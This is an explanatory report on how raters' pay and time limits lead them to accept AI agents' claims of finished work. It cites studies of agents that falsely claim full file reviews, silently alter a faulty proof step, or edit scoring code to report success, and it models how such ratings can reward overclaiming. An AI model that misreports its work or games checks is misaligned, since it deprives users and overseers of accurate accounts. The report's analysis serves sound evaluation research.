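# Piece-rate pay, time limits and why raters accept AI agents' claims of success

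## What a paid rater sees when an AI agent says it has finished

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Companies that develop agents rely on paid raters to judge whether an agent did what it was asked to do, and they use many of those judgments in training. Raters often get this work through a vendor, a company that recruits and pays them and sells their judgments to the developer. The vendor's pay per judgment and time limit can affect whether a rater has any reason to check what the agent did instead of accepting its claim that it finished.

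In an invented but ordinary rating task, somebody gives an agent a folder with the 100 source files of a billing service and asks it to review every file and write one page on the most serious security risks. The agent lists the folder, opens some files, runs a few searches and produces a tidy page describing four risks. It ends with the message "I reviewed all 100 files. The brief is complete." The rater has the instruction, the closing message and the page, and must approve or reject the work.

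A run is one attempt like this, from the instruction to the closing message. The closing message is the final report, and the page of risks is the output. The log is the full record of each action the agent took and its result. In this run, the log shows that the agent opened 62 files. One of the 38 it never opened contains code that stores customers' full card numbers, and the page doesn't mention it. The final report therefore contains a false success claim, which is a statement that the agent did the work, or succeeded at it, when the log or the output shows otherwise.

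Reading the page more carefully wouldn't help the rater much, because all four risks may be real and the problem is what the page leaves out. A check would help, meaning any comparison of the final report with the log, the output or a repeat of the work. The quickest check here is to count the files the agent opened. A rater who approves the work based on the final report alone is accepting that report at face value.

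Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built working versions of this task for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, including a security audit of a 100-file billing service with planted flaws. They count a claim as false if it contradicts the record of the agent's tool calls, regardless of the agent's motives or whether the delivered work happens to be correct. The test is lenient, since a file counts as covered if one line unique to it appears anywhere in a tool result. About half of the incomplete reviews still came with an explicit claim of full coverage. In others the agent didn't mention the gap, which isn't a false claim but leaves a rater who reads only the final report just as badly informed.

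Some raters see every step of an agent's run. In Turing's *CUA Evaluation Contributor*, a vendor's terms for people who judge computer-use agents, the rater gets the goal and a list of subgoals, and must score each step from a screenshot, the action and the agent's stated reasoning. The annotators for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of such agents, read every screenshot, thought and action before giving a verdict, and two senior reviewers decided the runs on which the annotators disagreed. In other jobs the log is hidden or a click away, and at the far extreme the rater has only a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer. Even when the full log is on screen, a run can go past 200 steps, and a rater can score a step without looking at it closely.

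### Who the rater works for

The developer that wants the judgments usually isn't the rater's employer. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The platforms mostly rely on what Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* calls pieceworkers, who have no employment contract.

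Information gets lost along this chain. For *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, AlgorithmWatch interviewed contractors for Outlier, a vendor owned by the data company Scale AI, and for its competitors. Most Outlier workers did not know who the client was. Projects ran under code names, and non-disclosure agreements kept workers from discussing them. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, after which the vendor delivers data in weekly batches. His example is a six-week contract worth roughly $500,000. Buyers expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. But the developer can't tell from a batch whether an approval took forty minutes of log reading or forty seconds, unless the vendor also passes on timing data or a record of what the rater opened.

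Four terms describe the conditions a rater decides under. A piece rate is a fixed payment per finished task, however long it takes. Turing pays this way, with higher rates for longer runs. A paid-time cap is the number of minutes per task after which hourly pay falls or stops, as Outlier workers described to AlgorithmWatch. A target time is how long a vendor expects a rater to spend on a task, and the vendor enforces it through warnings or removal rather than through pay. An audit is a review of a finished rating, with consequences for the rater if the rating was wrong.

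Turing's terms are unusual in that they directly concern agent runs. Nearly everyone AlgorithmWatch spoke to was writing prompts or judging chatbot answers. It seems reasonable to expect that a time limit that puts pressure on someone comparing two chatbot answers would put at least as much on someone reading a 200-step log, but that is an inference. Any use of workers' accounts of chatbot rating as evidence about agent rating depends on the same kind of inference.

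### How a rating becomes training

A rater may judge a single run, by approving or rejecting it or scoring it from 1 to 5, or choose between two runs. In the classic method Lambert describes, the developer collects many such pairwise choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The original model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to see these new answers, but their scores still reflect the raters' habits.

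The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn raters' choices into scores. If two runs have scores a and b, the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)) that a rater will prefer the first, so equal scores mean an even split. If raters pick the first kind of run three times out of four, training pushes its score above the other's by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

Some training methods adjust the model directly from the pairs, or even from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, without a reward model. A developer can also keep only the runs that passed and train the agent to imitate them. An approved run with a false final report then becomes an example of how to finish a job.

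Human ratings are only one source of training signal, and for agents they may well not be the largest. When a program can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests, the developer can reward the agent for passing without using raters. For other tasks, developers increasingly have another AI model grade the agent's work against a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular task. The agent in *ParaAgent* (2026) learned partly from an AI judge that is given the user's task, the results the tools returned and the final answer. An answer can get the full score of 1.5 only if it passes on quality, faithfulness to the tool results and usefulness. If it fails on any of these, it can score at most 0.5, and if it makes claims that the tool results don't support, it can score at most zero. When a task comes with a scoring program, the program replaces the judge.

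This judge's pay in effect includes a check. The design rules out credit for the billing-service report, but only if the judge notices the missing files, which isn't guaranteed.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human ratings are also used to check automated judges. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which presents a training environment for computer-use agents, uses an AI judge to decide which runs enter the training data. To test the judge's reliability, three annotators re-scored a sample of runs without seeing its scores. Of 480 runs that the judge had accepted, the annotators rated 475 as full successes and five as partial ones. That is a strong result if the annotators looked at what happened in each run. If they relied on the agents' final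 reports, a judge that also trusted those reports would have scored just as well.

Raters who accept an agent's claim of success without reading the log all err in the same direction, toward the claim, so collecting more ratings or taking a majority vote doesn't remove the error. Independent mistakes, by contrast, tend to cancel out over many ratings. Face-value acceptance is therefore an exception to Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased.

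### What accepting false claims does to the agent

As a hypothetical example, suppose the developer counts an approval as a reward of 1 and a rejection as 0. Raters approve 60% of the failed runs in which the agent claims success, because many of them don't check, and 10% of the failed runs in which it admits failure, perhaps because some of the partial work was useful. A failed run then earns an average of 0.6 if the agent falsely claims success and 0.1 if it admits failure, even though the work is equally bad in both cases.

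Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, makes behavior more frequent when it scores above the agent's own average. Suppose the agent currently claims success in half of its failed runs. Its average score on those runs is 0.35, with a false claim scoring 0.60 and an admission 0.10, so training makes false claims more frequent. Once the agent claims success in nine failed runs out of ten, the average has risen to 0.55, and an admission is 0.45 below it instead of 0.25. Throughout this shift, a false claim still scores higher than an admission.

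Now suppose the vendor halves the acceptance of false claims, from 60% to 30%. That is a big improvement in rating quality, and the false claim still earns three times as much as the admission. The pull is weaker but points the same way. It ends only when the two rates meet, and it reverses if raters approve honest admissions more often than false claims. (With pairwise choices, the equivalent point is an even split between the two kinds of final report.)

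Checking can narrow the gap between the two rates by lowering the first, and giving credit for an honest account of a failure can narrow it by raising the second. OpenAI has tried the second approach. According to Smyth and colleagues, after its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting that they had failed. But later OpenAI models still misled the reader in most of the incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests.

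The incentive to claim success falsely also grows with the difficulty of the work. If an agent succeeds with probability p, claiming success every time instead of admitting failures gains it 0.5 × (1 − p) per run, using the numbers above. That is 0.05 for an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and 0.35 for one that succeeds three times in ten. Agents fail more often on long, tedious runs, which are also the runs a rater would need the most time to check.

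A reward model can make things worse if it is given only the final report, because it can't distinguish true claims of success from false ones and has to score them the same. Suppose half of the success claims are true and raters approve 95% of those. If they also approve 60% of the false ones, every success claim scores about 0.78, against 0.1 for an admission of failure. Even if raters rejected every false claim, the shared score would only drop to about 0.48. Careful raters are not enough in this setup, because the agent gets the same reward for true and false claims however well raters tell them apart. The reward model needs the log as well.

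*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case, in which evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. It proves that, under certain conditions, training on their feedback is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it was, takes extra steps to make a good impression, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, noting that human evaluators may lack the time and capacity to assess a full log.

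Call the true value of an agent's behavior J and the value the evaluator perceives J + E, where E is the evaluator's error. Training picks the behavior with the highest perceived value. If that behavior is truly worse than the best available one, its E must be larger by at least the difference in J. Checking the agent's work reduces this extra error, but training will pick the better behavior only once the extra error is smaller than the difference in J.

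This shows that accepting claims at face value could teach agents to make false ones, but not that it has. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that raters reward convincing summaries, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their work. They also offer an explanation in which raters do nothing wrong. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported, training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only later, on harder tasks. For o3, they report that OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. But a grader need not be a person. Anthropic, for example, uses the word for AI models and fixed rules.

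None of these works traces an agent's false claims to how a vendor paid its raters. To do that, someone would have to collect ratings of the same runs under two pay schemes, train one copy of the agent on each set of ratings, and compare what the two copies write when they fail.

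## How long it takes to check an agent's claim

A rater can do four things with a finished run, from quickest to slowest: read the final report, open the output, search or read the log, and repeat the work or run tests on it. Only the last three are checks, and doing a slower one doesn't make the quicker ones unnecessary. For example, a rater can read a whole log and still miss a fault that a glance at the output would have shown.

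### Four levels of check

A rater can read the final report in about a minute, but will catch few problems beyond those the agent admits. A confident tone is almost no evidence that the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' closing messages with the end state of the software they worked in. In one set of tasks, agents used the same confident language whether or not their actions had succeeded. In another, built around personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents designed to declare when they were done. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents looked around briefly and then said they had finished. So a rater can't safely skip the check because a task looks simple.

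A rater who opens the output can see work that is missing, broken or plainly wrong, and can also catch problems that don't show in the log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart. In one run, the participant read in the log that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Logs often mix the agent's own descriptions of its actions with the results of those actions, and a rater has to tell the two apart.

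Even this level of checking takes a while for a large piece of work. Evaluators for the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how much remote work AI can do, judged finished projects as a reasonable client would. They took 11.4 minutes on average and had been asked to take no more than 20. As with the billing-service brief, evaluators can't tell from the output how the agent produced it.

The log shows whether claims about the process are true, such as which files the agent opened, whether it ran the tests, and where a number came from. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the result looked fine and only the log revealed the problem. Agents had found the answers in online blogs, copied a fix from the later history of the same project, or edited the scoring code so that it reported success. But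 people overlook things in logs. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

Repeating the work, or running tests on it, catches wrong results even when they look good. Tests take the rater little time if somebody has already written them, but they check only what their author thought of. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Tests can also reject good work. In a different benchmark, an overly strict scoring rule lowered one model's score by 17%.

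Repeating the work takes about as long as doing it. For a SWE-bench task, that is roughly an hour for an experienced engineer, according to *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026). Repeating the work also doesn't verify claims about how the agent did it. A rater could redo the billing-service audit, find the same four risks, and approve a report with the false claim that the audit covered 100 files.

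### What OverclaimBench found

Smyth and colleagues provide the best numbers on how much a reader of final reports would miss. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, contains the billing-service audit and four similar jobs: a security review of an infrastructure configuration, a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. The smallest jobs have 100 files and the largest has 519 documents. In every job, all the files together fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once, so agents that skipped files didn't skip them for lack of room.

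Twelve models did each job 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code jobs, leaving 1,140 runs. A program then searched each log and counted a file as touched if the log contained at least one line unique to that file. The file's name appearing in a folder listing was not enough.

Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%). The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs (35.9% of all runs) and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

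Based on the same counts, a rater who rejected every run in which the agent admitted a gap and approved all the others would approve 988 runs. In 622 of those (63%), the agent had skipped at least one file.

To test whether a false claim of complete review matters if the brief is good anyway, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each job, such as a backup routine that reports success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Some of that difference may come from pooling all five jobs, since a job in which agents skip many files may also have better-hidden defects. But reading almost certainly matters. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap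 missed even more defects (76.8%), but their readers knew that the review was partial.

These rates may not apply to agent work in general. All five jobs are file reviews, and an agent that books travel or fills in forms may behave differently. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they tuned the jobs mainly against Claude Opus. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified what each final report claimed about its coverage and decided whether it described each planted defect. Mistakes in classifying the claims would change the 80.4% and the 35.9%, but not the 67.9%, which comes from the logs alone.

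### Some claims are much cheaper to test than others

A rater can check the claim "I reviewed all 100 files" by searching a complete log for a distinctive line from each file. This is more reliable than searching for file names, which takes seconds per file but can give wrong results. A folder listing puts all 100 names in the log before the agent has opened any file, and a command that prints a whole folder can show a file's contents without its name.

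The main agent can hand part of its work to subagents, whose activity can be in separate records. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these records before counting anything. A rater who searches only the main log might reject a true claim.

The rater can check a sample of the 100 files instead of searching for all of them. In the invented billing-service run, the agent skipped 38. If the rater picks five files at random and searches for a line from each, the chance that the agent opened all five is (62 × 61 × 60 × 59 × 58) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 9%. So five searches, perhaps three minutes of work, would expose the false claim 91% of the time. Smaller gaps are much harder to catch this way. If the agent had skipped only three files, the same five searches would expose the claim 14% of the time.

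A rater can't verify the claim "The analysis is correct" by searching a log. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A log search would confirm that the model had opened the file, but to find the fault, someone who knows the mathematics has to work through the proof as written.

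The time it takes to check a claim can vary widely within one job. For *One note in three* (2026), a clinician reviewed 16 findings about medical notes written by AI scribes, taking a median of two minutes per finding. When the note and a quoted piece of evidence were enough to decide, the clinician needed less than 90 seconds. The slowest finding, about a missing working diagnosis, took 13.9 minutes because the clinician had to go through the whole transcript to confirm that the diagnosis wasn't there. With only one clinician and 16 findings, the exact figures don't mean much. But a flat time allowance per task, which some vendors set, would have been too long for most of these findings and far too short for the slowest.

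Claims of completeness also take longer to confirm than to refute. A rater can refute "I reviewed all 100 files" by finding one file the agent didn't read, but has to account for every file to confirm it.

### Reading a whole run

Sometimes checking a run means reading all of it. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues collected 1,794 coding-agent runs totaling more than 63,000 steps, or about 35 steps per run. They judged that labeling them all by hand would be "prohibitively expensive", so an AI model drafted the labels. Two people then read each failed run in full and made the final decisions.

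Assuming a rater spends 20 seconds on each step, reading 35 steps takes about 12 minutes, not including time spent examining the output. The failed runs that Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected for *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, which would take 52 minutes to read. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Recovery* that a typical task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for computer-use agents, needs more than 300 tool calls, which would take more than 100 minutes at 20 seconds each.

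One way to judge whether 20 seconds is realistic is to compare it with the timings in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), for which Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts study 184 failed runs. The work took 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a run. The runs average 22 steps, so the experts spent about 74 seconds on each step. At that pace, a run of 35 steps would take 43 minutes. But the experts had a harder job than a rater who only approves or rejects, because they had to find the step that caused the failure, sometimes by visiting the same websites as the agent, and then settle the doubtful cases together.

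The time it takes to check a run seems to depend at least as much on what annotators have to do as on the run's length. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators only had to judge errors that an AI model had already flagged. At the other extreme, the annotators for *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labeled each error in a run with its type, location and severity.

| Source | What people had to do | Average time per run |
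|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Decide whether the agent's answer was correct, using the log and a browser | 3.9 minutes |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Judge finished work as a client would | 11.4 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Judge errors flagged by an AI model | about 20 minutes (customer service) or 30 minutes (data science) |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Find the step that caused the failure | about 27 minutes |
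| Deshpande and colleagues | Label the errors in a run | about 2 hours (software bugs) |

Pisupati and colleagues give the two-hour figure, citing *TRAIL*. They estimate that doing such a task from scratch takes half that time, so fully annotating a run can take longer than repeating the work.

None of these times is long enough to read every word of a long log. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, average 65,100 tokens, the units in which language models process text. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 49,000 words, or nearly three and a half hours of reading at 240 words a minute. The researchers considered unguided reading too slow, and their annotators started from passages an AI model had picked out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes interviews with 17 developers who use agents in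 their own work, and they mostly described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than reading everything.

The shortest time in the table also came with many mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve new participants a soft limit of five minutes per answer. With the ordinary log display, they judged 73% of the answers correctly. Of the 48 answers they judged, 24 were wrong, and the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of these. They spent almost as long on the wrong answers they accepted (252 seconds on average) as on the ones they caught (271 seconds).

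A redesigned display, with a checklist of requirements and links to the evidence, made people slightly faster. By the same calculation, they again accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, this time with more confidence. The sample is small and the participants weren't paid raters, but the results suggest that four minutes with the full log and an open browser isn't enough to catch errors reliably.

### Agreeing that a run failed and agreeing why

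A slow check would be easier to justify if it gave a dependable answer. One way to test this is to have two people check the same run and see whether they agree. Their agreement depends heavily on the question they are asked.

For *CUA-Recovery*, ten graduate students read the instructions, actions and screenshots of computer-use runs and marked each item on a checklist as passed or failed. Two people independently labeled a sample of runs from each of three agents. They agreed in 89.2%, 97.7% and 98.6% of cases on whether the agent had fully completed the task.

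Raw agreement overstates how reliable raters are when most runs fail, because two people who reject nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c the rate expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 98.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.86, which implies that chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. Kappa ranges from 0.77 to 0.88 across the three agents, which is still good.

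Annotators agree much less on causes. For *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer science graduate students had to name the earliest step that introduced a decisive error and was never repaired. When two of them labeled the same run, they named the same step 40.3% of the time and came within five steps 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

The outcome is easier to judge because the evidence tends to be in one place. A person compares the end state with the request and chooses between two verdicts. Of the failures that Hu and colleagues labeled, 602 showed the error somewhere in the record, and in 60% of those it first became evident at the final step. The median delay after the original mistake was 17 steps. In one run, a user had asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on, and the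 mistake became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported completion. Someone who compares the final order with the order history can tell that the run failed, but has to go back 40 steps to find out why.

To find the cause of a failure, an annotator also has to imagine how the run would have gone if the agent had acted differently. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if replacing that one action with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. The cause is the earliest such error. The annotator has no log of the corrected run and may have to imagine it for many different steps. Even the experts in that study marked 15% to 30% of their own answers as uncertain.

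Annotators agree more when they have more help. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.73 on the critical step. They were the researchers themselves, and they had a reference solution and access to the agent's environment. Each also saw many agents attempt the same task. Zhao and colleagues report kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for their main labels, but both annotators worked from the same AI draft, which may have made their answers more similar. Having an AI model do the whole job doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an AI annotator read each log from start to finish and rated its confidence as high for 38 runs and as medium or low for 57.

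A rater who approves or rejects runs needs to know whether the work succeeded and whether the final report is true. The rater can judge both without finding the step where the run went wrong, and requiring that step on the rating form adds a lot of reading time and produces unreliable answers. Even when raters agree closely on outcomes, they may not have checked the agent's claims.

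## How data-labeling vendors pay raters and limit their time

Checking an agent's run can take from four minutes to most of an hour, and raters' willingness to spend that time depends partly on whether they are paid for it. Most public information about vendors' terms comes from workers who talk to reporters, a union survey and lawsuits. Nearly all of these accounts concern chatbot ratings or prompt writing, not agent runs.

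### Advertised rates

Vendors usually quote an hourly rate, and rates vary widely. The table combines advertised rates with rates that workers reported. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports rates that Yale researcher Julián Posada found Outlier advertising. For *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025), Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, whose raters judge Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), in The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 data workers, many of whom had worked for Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals such as lawyers and screenwriters. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) is a survey of 160 US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity,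 an advocacy group.

| Work | Vendor | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US physicians evaluating AI answers | Outlier | up to $180 | Infobae |
| Copywriting | Mercor | from $45 | Dzieza |
| Rating Google's AI ("super raters", often with advanced degrees) | GlobalLogic | from $21 | Bansal |
| Rating Google's AI (generalists) | GlobalLogic | from $16 | Bansal |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta | Mercor | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |
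| Prompting chatbots and judging their answers, UK | Outlier | $15 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Rating search results, US | Telus | $12 to $14 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Swahili work in Tanzania | Outlier | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines | Outlier | up to $7.50 | Infobae |

The highest pay rates get the attention. One column is titled *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) describes being drawn in by another woman's online comment, which said that Mercor was paying writers $150 an hour and that it was easy money. Fowler then filled out ten applications and spent 20 unpaid hours on tests before she got her first contract.

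A rough calculation suggests that most Mercor contractors either earn far less than $150 an hour or get very little work. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day, and Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both figures describe the same period, the average contractor earns about $470 a week, or roughly three hours' pay at $150 an hour.

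Rates can also fall while the work stays the same. In November 2025, Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta that had about 5,000 people in its Slack workspace. It invited them to a new project, which involved the same work but paid 24% less.

A rater who earned the advertised rate for every minute of work would lose no pay by reading a log to the end, so the terms that decide which minutes are paid matter more than the rate itself.

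### Paid-time caps

Outlier workers gave AlgorithmWatch the most detailed description of a time cap. An on-screen timer ran while they worked, and they earned the full rate until they reached the task's limit. Anyone who needed longer could abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. Some projects had a second limit, and workers who hadn't finished by then got nothing for the task. Two workers on different continents confirmed this. One affected worker, a US teacher with a PhD, had spent two hours reworking a document. The system flagged two problems, but the teacher could find only one before time ran out.

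A former Outlier worker gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity a similar account of tasks with a one-hour maximum. The worker had also done adversarial probing (trying to make a model misbehave) in two-hour slots, and earned nothing if the model hadn't misbehaved by the end of the slot.

Telus seems to use a milder version, at least on some tasks. One worker there had to check YouTube videos for rule violations and was paid for five minutes per video, though a video could last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would still be paid for five.

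A limit on paid time turns advertised hourly pay into a fixed price per task for any rater who needs longer than the limit. At $14 an hour, a rater with five minutes of paid time gets $1.17 whether the review takes five minutes or ten. Outlier pays for the extra minutes, but at a reduced rate. Where the task expires unpaid, raters have even more reason to finish within the limit, because they also lose the pay for the time before it. With a one-hour limit, a rater who submits a half-checked rating at minute 59 gets an hour's pay, while one who needs 70 minutes to check carefully gets nothing.

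Time caps also appear in an interview that the Turkish news site Bianet published in October 2026 with "Victoria", a communications freelancer who had worked on a project for a leading AI lab. She said that the client sharply cut the time for each task soon after she started, and that workers weren't paid for tasks that ran over. Bianet doesn't name the vendor and "Victoria" is a pseudonym, so it's hard to know how widely her account applies beyond her project.

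The lawsuits make similar claims about Outlier. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco on December 10, 2024. He alleged that the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payment when work exceeded a time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) also reports an allegation that workers got too little time to write safety data, such as draft responses to questions about self-harm.

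McKinney's claims are one side of a dispute, and many of the people who talked to AlgorithmWatch were also unhappy with Outlier. But they all describe the same mechanism in some detail, from several countries and to different interviewers. Outlier very likely used paid-time caps on a number of projects in 2024 and 2025. It is much less clear what share of its projects had caps and how often raters reached them.

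### Target times and shrinking timers

Most of the GlobalLogic accounts are about target times, which put pressure on raters even when every minute is paid. One rater Bansal interviewed had 30 minutes for each task when she joined in early 2024. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate a response of around 500 words, sometimes more.

Reading a 500-word response at 240 words a minute takes about two minutes, so the cut left her about 13 minutes to check whether the response was true, down from about 28. She told Bansal that the shorter timer made her question the quality of her own work.

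Other people on Google projects had even less time. Rachael Sawyer, who moderated AI output for GlobalLogic, had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. A worker for Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity in 2025 that she fact-checked all day, had five minutes per task, and had her times closely monitored.

Managers can also pressure raters to work faster without setting a formal time limit. When Rebecca Jackson-Artis joined GlobalLogic in fall 2024, her managers told her that quality mattered more than quantity and that there was no time limit. Within days they were asking why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later, by her account, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was putting out.

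In a video interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, GlobalLogic super rater Andrew Lauzon said managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour on their own research. A rater who does that is using one AI system's claim to judge another's, or possibly the same system's, which is close to accepting an agent's final report at face value.

Low standards can also come from the client's instructions. In 2023, Google asked raters of Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to judge answers using their current knowledge or a quick web search. Under the guidelines, quoted in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters did not need to perform "a rigorous fact check". One example in the training documents involved dosage advice for a blood pressure drug. A rater who followed these instructions could approve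 a false answer, so a quick approval doesn't always mean the rater was careless.

Mercor's tasks are bigger, so its time targets are in hours instead of minutes. Dzieza describes a retail expert who had to invent requests for analytics dashboards that a model would fail to carry out. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, they got more requirements, less time and lower pay.

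Workers who missed a time target were removed. "Chris", who used to produce reality television, saw colleagues post in Slack that they had gone over the target on a difficult task and hoped that was all right, and they were gone the next day. He began switching off Insightful, the software that tracked his working time, and finishing tasks unpaid. The retail expert also switched it off, then had chatbots help write her prompts and make them sound more human, although Mercor forbids using AI.

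This unpaid work also makes the vendor's records inaccurate. If the person who took six hours logs three and a half, the vendor sees a worker who met the target and has no reason to think the target is too short. A vendor that relied on these recorded times to decide how long raters need to read agents' logs carefully would tend to allow too little time.

Managers who shrink time targets may still care about quality. People across the industry told Dzieza that a lab orders data, looks at the first batch and changes its instructions. The new version takes longer to do, but the vendor has already given the lab a cost estimate, so it cuts pay or tries to make people work faster. Competition adds to the pressure. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting in which the head of Google rating projects told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the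 project. If agent work follows the same cycle, a vendor whose agent runs get longer in the middle of a contract would also have to choose between cutting pay and trying to make raters work faster.

### Bonuses, queues and unpaid minutes

Some bonuses reward speed without limiting the time for each task. Thomas Le Bonniec spent two years studying Outlier for DiPLab, a research collective in Paris. According to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, a Reuters story from October 2026, workers told him about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked all 24 hours without a break would have about seven minutes per task. The bonus adds 50 cents to a dollar per task, but only for people who reach 200, so someone at task 180 in the last hour has a strong reason to rush.

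Whether a shared task queue discourages checking depends on how much work remains when a rater decides how long to spend on a task. On one of the Mercor projects that Dzieza describes, managers announced a new batch in Slack and everyone rushed to it, while a bar on the screen showed how many tasks were left. In Victoria's case, the project's workforce tripled, tasks disappeared within seconds, and she went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. A rater who spends forty minutes on one log may find nothing left afterward. But if the queue is already empty, the current task is the only paid work available, and an hourly rater earns the most by using all the time allowed.

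Much of raters' working time is unpaid. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. John, the UK worker in AlgorithmWatch's account, did 36 hours of paid work in three months and 12 hours of unpaid training. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers suing Scale AI, says the company also required workers to spend unpaid time getting to know a project.

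Unpaid preparation can reduce accuracy because raters who read the instructions on their own time have reason to skim them, and the instructions define what counts as a good rating. Chris turned off the tracker while reading instructions so that the time wouldn't count against his target.

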